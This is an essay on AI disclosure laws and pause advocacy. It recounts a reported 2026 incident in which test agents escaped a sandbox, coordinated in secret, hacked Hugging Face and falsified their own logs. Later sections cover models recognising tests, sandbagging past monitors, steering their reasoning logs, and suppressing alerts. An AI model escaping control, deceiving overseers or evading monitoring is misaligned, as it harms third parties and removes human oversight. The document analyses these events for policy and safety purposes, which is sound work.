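A warning shot is a frightening but survivable AI incident that could move governments to act. Disclosure rules might expose one, and for someone who wants strict limits on AI, that may be the best reason to support them.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that two events in 2026 did the most to build support for action in Congress. AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin guesses that only another shock at least as great would change President Trump's mind or produce the majorities needed to override his veto. That shock might be an AI system that seeks long-term power, an attack that disables critical infrastructure, or a pandemic.

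Disclosure rules matter most for incidents that a company could otherwise keep quiet. If a model deceived its developer to get around safety controls but hurt nobody, outsiders might never hear about it. SB 53 treats some deception of this kind as a critical safety incident, according to the National Law Review, so the developer would have to report it. The report would go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, and its value as a warning would depend on what officials did next.

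Even a very public warning can fail to bring reform. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The incident got a lot of press, and a court convicted Morris. But Bommasani and colleagues say policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and left the underlying security flaws in place. Wiblin wants people to draft good AI legislation before the next shock, while they have time to think carefully.

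### Minimum standards and imperfect laws

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that the law can protect careful companies from careless competitors. He imagines a company that tests a model for six months while its rival tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months next time, then to two. A legal minimum would remove the advantage of testing too little. New York set similar rules for cybersecurity, covering financial institutions in 2017 and any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Bores notes that Wall Street didn't leave.

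This is a good argument for a minimum standard, but the disclosure laws hardly set one. Bores was writing before the RAISE Act lost its rule against unreasonably dangerous releases. A company can now cut its testing from six months to three, publish the change, and still comply.

Disclosure could still slow the race if developers are frightened enough. In the higher-risk example in the previous section, each developer would stop if it knew the other had stopped, so reliable information about a rival could persuade both to hold back. In the lower-risk example, a developer that learned its rival had paused would see a chance to get ahead.

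Peter Salib (2025) argues in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that short timelines are a reason to accept imperfect laws. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, was replying to writers who agreed that AI could cause mass deaths but opposed the bills meant to prevent them. They objected that the bills used vague terms, would be hard to enforce and might burden small companies. Salib answered that almost any law has these problems, and that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if a better one is likely. He saw little chance that Congress would pass one, and he called four years "an eternity in the world of AI".

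He was defending the original RAISE bill, which carried penalties of $10 million to $30 million. His argument still works for the weaker version that became law, since a weak law can be better than none. But that doesn't mean a weak law is enough, or that people who want a halt should spend their time campaigning for weak laws.

### What each measure is worth to someone who wants a ban

Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can support nearly all of these measures while expecting little from them on their own. Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks is probably a small improvement, since most leading developers already do. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might make them more careful, or it might lead them to promise less.

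Capability tests, which measure whether a model can do dangerous things, are more useful because they give policymakers better information, and a future law could require shutting down a model that crossed a threshold. But a test doesn't make a model safe, and it gives developers a score to aim for. It can also miss a danger if the model detects the test, which Bommasani and colleagues say models can often do.

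A government has to know about a training run to stop it, so a compute limit would need a rule requiring developers to give notice of large runs. Notice would achieve little without the limit, because officials would learn that a dangerous project was about to start and have no power to prevent it.

Incident reporting depends more on luck than testing does. There may be no serious incident before a catastrophe, or the developer may not notice it, or it may happen too late for anyone to respond. Whistleblower protection is easy to support because it costs very little and might expose behaviour that a company would hide, though its effect on extinction risk is still likely to be small.

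### Opportunity cost and regulation fatigue

A campaigner who spends a month on a disclosure bill can't spend that month on a ban, which would reduce the risk of extinction much more if it passed. This tradeoff matters a lot to a group choosing its main campaign. But a group already working on a ban gives up almost nothing by issuing a statement supporting a disclosure bill, as long as the bill isn't competing with a stronger one.

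Another worry is regulation fatigue, in which legislators pass a weak law and then feel they have dealt with the problem. But a modest law might instead make a stricter one seem less radical. Psychologists have looked for a similar "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for this effect in individuals, and legislatures may behave differently.

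A draft of SB 53 raised a more specific version of this worry. It would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators might then have considered the matter settled and refused to require audits sooner, even though transformative AI could arrive before 2030. The enacted law doesn't require annual audits, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so nobody can know whether the 2030 date would have done any harm. Illinois has since chosen a 2028 start date, which raises the same concern over a shorter period.

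So far, California seems willing to keep strengthening its AI rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audit rules could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Governor Newsom himself signed two laws in September that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. OpenAI had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53, for example by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

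Newsom went much further on November 18. He recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). He proposed these binding limits less than a year after SB 53 took effect, but the legislature would still have to enact them. The break-ins of summer 2026 may have done more than SB 53 to prompt the proposal. SB 53 may have helped mainly by giving Newsom and OpenAI something to build on.

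The best evidence that disclosure rules can displace stricter ones comes from New York, where duties modelled on California's SB 53 replaced a proposed rule against unreasonably dangerous releases. Without SB 53 to copy, the governor might have accepted the original rule, but she might also have vetoed the bill or negotiated a different compromise.

A weak federal law could do more damage if it overrode stricter state laws. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it would be inadequate. The tobacco case gives some reason for caution, because weak federal rules blocked states that wanted to go further. A federal disclosure law that left states free to do more would avoid this problem.

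### Complement or substitute

Most pause advocates, including Barnett and Scher, support disclosure alongside a halt but reject it as a substitute. Supporters of disclosure don't usually claim it is enough either. Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" in American AI policy.

The two sides disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Supporters of "trust but verify" would gather evidence first and tighten the rules as it comes in. That is reasonable if the danger grows gradually, early mistakes are survivable and governments act on what they learn. Pause advocates fear that the first conclusive evidence will be a catastrophe. They would impose strict limits now and relax them once developers can show that continuing is safe.

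Wiblin wants Congress to pass disclosure rules now, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and thinks it may already have the votes, even over a veto. But he doesn't expect these rules to be enough unless governments also slow the race while models are around the human level. He thinks the evidence increasingly suggests that AI research could be fully automated as soon as 2027. If so, the new Congress may have only months to move from disclosure rules to a slowdown.

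## What disclosure did and did not change in 2026

The best test so far of the pause advocates' claim about disclosure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack or the warning signs its staff had seen since May. The public found out anyway, and over the next four months OpenAI paused some of its training, shelved a model and faced a lawsuit from the state. Disclosure caused some of these events, though hardly any resulted from laws requiring it.

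### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were AI models that used software tools to work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It meant to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet.

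According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in training two months earlier, in May, when agents that couldn't complete their tasks started leaving each other messages in a shared piece of internal software. By May 26 some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

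On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared software, OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the software offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realize that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

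Agents got onto the internet again on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

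OpenAI's monitoring raised a separate alert on July 19. The company contacted Hugging Face again on July 20, and the two found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its role on July 21. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI then invited in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They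 also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts checked. This finding is important because OpenAI's plan for preventing another attack relies partly on closer monitoring.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. They had six days on its premises and could examine events from June 26 to July 13, but not the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that their drafting and editing took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in.

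Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, who thinks the investigators did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organizational failures. The public now has good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it mostly relies on OpenAI's account of what managers knew and when.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

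| Kind of incident | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Not on scale. An unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control both count, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. |
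| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably. |

The fourth kind doesn't require any injury. Agents falsified records during OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, which looks like an attempt to deceive. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

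There are good arguments that OpenAI didn't have to report. The falsification was small, and the agents' attempt to fool the test's scorer may not count as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. The exclusion wouldn't cover the May incidents, which happened in training, but an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone. A lawyer could still make a respectable case that OpenAI had to report, though the state evidently didn't accept it.

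The law's focus on injury came late in drafting. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. The narrower definition excluded many near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone gets hurt.

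A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, but a law about catastrophic AI risk should cover hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control and attacking another company. KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose data breaches when hackers break into their systems. No similar rule requires an AI developer to disclose hacking by its model.

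OpenAI may have told the state something in the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires for models used in-house, but the public can't check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Attempts to change the law

Scott Wiener's view of SB 53 became less favorable over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack because it could have applied in several ways.

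SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A shutdown switch probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test on June 27 and decided not to. An audit might have helped, because a good auditor could have asked who had to be told about an escaped agent and whether the people on call knew when to stop a test.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but on August 21 it asked for a stronger SB 53. It proposed monitoring for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls this a narrow definition. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an escape that reached the internet and did no damage there. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models getting around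 a developer's internal controls. A rule for all developers might also benefit OpenAI commercially, since its competitors would have to pay for the same monitoring.

By the end of November, nobody had reported an amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the legislature would have to change the definition of an incident outside that review. Newsom's response included an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

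On September 3, Senator Scott Wiener tried another approach with Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who led the writing of the New York and Illinois laws. They asked leading developers to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outside parties checking compliance. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, they stressed that the agreement would not replace government action.

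The letter is good evidence that the people who wrote America's main disclosure laws don't think those laws are enough. It also shows that disclosure had an effect, because they wrote it in response to the reports on the attack, but they could only make requests.

### The state's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued the company on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press reports on the lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53, and nobody had reported a penalty under the act by the end of November.

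Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He points out, for example, that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He argues that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. Voluntary disclosure has therefore not only documented a danger but also helped a government try to force a company to change.

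According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents, even after OpenAI had published a long report and invited in outsiders.

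Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, so the court order matters far more than the fines. The order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which no one can do under SB 53. But Bonta filed four months after the attack, and a court may take much longer to decide.

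The case may also discourage openness. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* notes that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests. A company that sees publishing details lead to a lawsuit may publish less next time. A reporting duty with real penalties would reduce this problem, because withholding details would also carry a legal risk.

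### Company promises under pressure

Anthropic rewrote its framework less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

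SB 53 allowed the change as long as Anthropic published and justified it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned about this weakness in the law in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar escape clause. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would make these judgements itself. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which KQED cites.

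Clauses like these can reasonably be defended, because in the two-developer example earlier, a company that stopped alone lost its position and barely reduced the danger. But if every company promises to be careful only while the others are, one careless release can free all of them from their promises. Publishing the conditions makes this easy to see but gives no one a reason to behave differently. The pause advocates' best evidence from 2026 is that the companies weakened their promises in public while the disclosure law worked as written.

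### What made the companies pause

The companies stopped some work in 2026, whether or not their policies required it. No disclosure law forced them to reveal the events that led to these pauses, but some pauses resulted from other kinds of disclosure.

| Action in 2026 | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the internal research model, July | Its own security alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
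| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | The attack, and possibly a duty to follow its own framework |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks, August | Its models' own break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models with tools, September | Further incidents, most of which it found itself |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests, and commercial interest |
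| Senate inquiry, September | Disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed in September | Unclear; it may have begun before OpenAI's disclosure |

OpenAI would probably have shut down ExploitGym in July even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, because agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert. As the victim, Hugging Face had more effect on what the public learned. When the two companies shared their findings on July 20, Hugging Face said its investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI chose to announce its role the next day, but it would have had trouble hiding it for long. Nobody was in a similar position to expose the May incidents, which OpenAI didn't reveal until August.

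SB 53 may have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level, and that it had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, and breaking the framework would violate SB 53. OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to be careful that month, so the law's contribution is hard to judge.

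The pause was also short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28. Six days later, it began releasing Astra, which it had classed as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's case is a reason not to read too much into a company's written policy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after dropping its pledge to pause. Anthropic had revealed its models' break-ins at three organizations only days after OpenAI's announcement, so one company's disclosure may have encouraged another's. But Anthropic would have wanted to find out what had gone wrong even without publicity.

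In September OpenAI paused training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Press accounts differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an agent that escaped on September 20, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI had found most of these problems itself. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

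A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the strongest evidence that companies can restrain themselves. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the release, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, and it already had a subpoena on the way. A harder test of self-restraint would be a dangerous model that was very profitable and behaved well in every demonstration.

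The government inquiries are better evidence for disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which he could hardly have done if nobody had revealed it. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, also demanded information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers the whole industry and is the first American enforcement action to look into rogue agents. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so disclosure may have added to it without starting it.

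These inquiries can do more than a report to California's emergency office, because investigators can demand documents and prosecutors can go to court. None of the inquiries had stopped a training run by the end of November.

### Faults of design and faults of kind

SB 53 failed to cover the attack because of a bad definition, which doesn't show that every disclosure law would fail. Better drafting could fix faults like a definition that excludes near misses. But even a well-written disclosure law would be limited, because information alone can't stop anyone.

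Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law's lack of compliance checks, which outside audits could fix. It also says the law sets no minimum standard for companies' commitments, provides for no emergency response, and doesn't require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use. Fixing these problems would require adding binding rules to the disclosure law. The group's critique supports the pause advocates' claim that disclosure alone is insufficient, but not their claim that only a halt would be enough.

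Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that disclosure works only when enforcement and performance standards back it up. It cites financial disclosure, which didn't prevent the crash of 2008, and nutrition labels, which haven't solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can leave a large problem in place, but not how much worse the problem would have been without it.

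The Hugging Face attack is a more direct test. If SB 53 had required developers to report every serious escape by an AI agent, whether or not anyone was hurt, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI's staff first noticed the escape. The table compares California's 15-day limit with New York's 72-hour limit.

| What OpenAI noticed | Report due in 15 days | Report due in 72 hours |
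|---|---|---|
| About May 26: agents communicating and reaching the internet | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: security alert during the test | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents in control of shared software | July 20 | July 8 |

The break-in began on July 11. Under either deadline, the state would have received a report on the May incident a month before that. Reports on the two later incidents would have been due before the break-in only under the shorter deadline. This assumes OpenAI would have recognized each incident as reportable, which is doubtful because its staff played down the June alert.

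The state couldn't have stopped the test after receiving such a report, but the duty to report might have helped inside OpenAI. Somebody would have had to decide whether the incident was reportable, and a lawyer or executive would probably have asked why agents were on the internet. That might have delayed the restart on July 7. Well-designed disclosure can prevent harm when a company is careless, because it gets information to people who would act on it.

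Independent investigations would fix another weakness. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. If the law required such investigations, companies couldn't block awkward questions about their managers, and investigators wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

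Better drafting of disclosure laws can't fix everything that went wrong. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had the most important facts and let the test continue. More information might have changed their minds, but they had no rule requiring them to stop. A disclosure law doesn't supply one unless it also specifies what must happen after an alarming report.

The escape on September 20 came after OpenAI had published its findings and tightened its security. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, which was a big improvement on July. But the training run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Rapid detection would not have been enough for a system that could do irreversible damage in those two hours.

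## Whether warnings would come early enough to act on

A reporting rule can warn a government only about dangers somebody has noticed, and the warning helps only if the government can act before the harm happens. So when pause advocates claim that governments would respond too late, they are claiming both that safety tests may miss a dangerous model and that even a clear warning would leave too little time. Evidence that tests can miss dangers grew stronger in 2026. Whether a government would have enough time depends on whose forecast is right and whether it already has the power it needs.

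### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Astra in September, has some of the best recent evidence. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

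Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo thought the low rates were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

OpenAI also ran a more realistic test, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work. Astra showed test awareness in 9.6% of these and Sol in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. On tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement isn't just a result of behaving better when it thinks it is being tested.

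Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought can't settle whether the model recognizes tests, because it might recognize one without writing that down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies models' propensity to distinguish tests from real use and also their ability to do so, which a count of remarks does little to measure.

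Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it. It often suspected that the environment was simulated, sometimes for good reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, these results exaggerate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

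METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, before Astra came out, and was reassured that the model's faults were so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

Astra fits that description. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and planted an off-limits target beside each one. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's training may have worked, or Astra may be better at recognizing what testers want to see. The coding simulation supports the first explanation, and so does the timing of the tests, several of which OpenAI built after it had finished training Astra. But METR thinks no ordinary pre-release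 evaluation can rule out evasion, because that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Reasoning logs that reveal less

The obvious way to catch a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons is to read its chain of thought, and developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to do this. OpenAI found that monitoring worked less well on Astra than on Sol. Astra's reasoning logs were shorter and more often empty, and they often left out evidence the monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in two of the test environments.

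Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning log. OpenAI asked its models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In logs of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. At least for easy questions, the log may not contain the reasoning that produced the answer.

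The most important finding for disclosure laws is that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, or "sandbag", Astra could do so without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging. If a model hid its abilities this way, an honest developer could file a falsely reassuring report.

Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags without instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the worrying results come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test, a specialized monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage attempts. However, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice. OpenAI says that if future models show the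 same decline, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors".

Luisa Rodriguez's account of Astra, in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, is broadly right but goes further than these documents. She says Astra could recognize a test around half the time, which matches Apollo's result at the maximum setting but not the 9.6% in OpenAI's coding simulation. She also says Astra wrote much less when told that someone was reading its reasoning. OpenAI saw this too, but says only that it can happen in one of its evaluations. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's statement was about the limits of its own short test, and OpenAI had other evidence when it decided to release the model.

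### Tasks too long to measure

Governments also need to know what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a common measure, METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can run by itself.

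The method needs tasks that are too hard for the best models, and METR had nearly run out of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

Cheating made Sol's time horizon even harder to measure. Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

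The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Officials who relied on this measure could be badly wrong about how much time they had. By comparison, METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, or only two months of progress.

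Officials would still have other evidence. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depended on judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

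Outside testing can also cover less than people might assume. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and studied how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. A transparency report could truthfully mention METR's involvement, and a reader could easily mistake that for a general safety check.

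### From a warning to a working rule

Even if a test reveals a serious danger, someone still has to report it, officials have to decide what to do, a legislature may have to pass a law, and an agency has to put it into effect.

The early steps alone can take months. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and deeper investigations take much longer. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its report on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so officials reading the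 public version largely have to trust METR's judgement.

Deciding how to respond to a warning also takes time. OpenAI first noticed its escaped agents in May, and Governor Newsom proposed binding limits almost six months later, in November.

Legislation is usually slower still. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, in September 2024. The first legally required outside audits in the US will begin in Illinois in January 2028, about 40 months later. METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table shows how much a one-hour time horizon would grow over those 40 months at each rate.

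| Doubling time | Doublings in 40 months | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 10 | About 1,000 hours, or half a working year |
| Seven months | Nearly 6 | About 50 hours, or a little over a working week |

This calculation is only illustrative, and the trend may not hold. Being able to do tasks a thousand times longer does not mean an AI is a thousand times more dangerous. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

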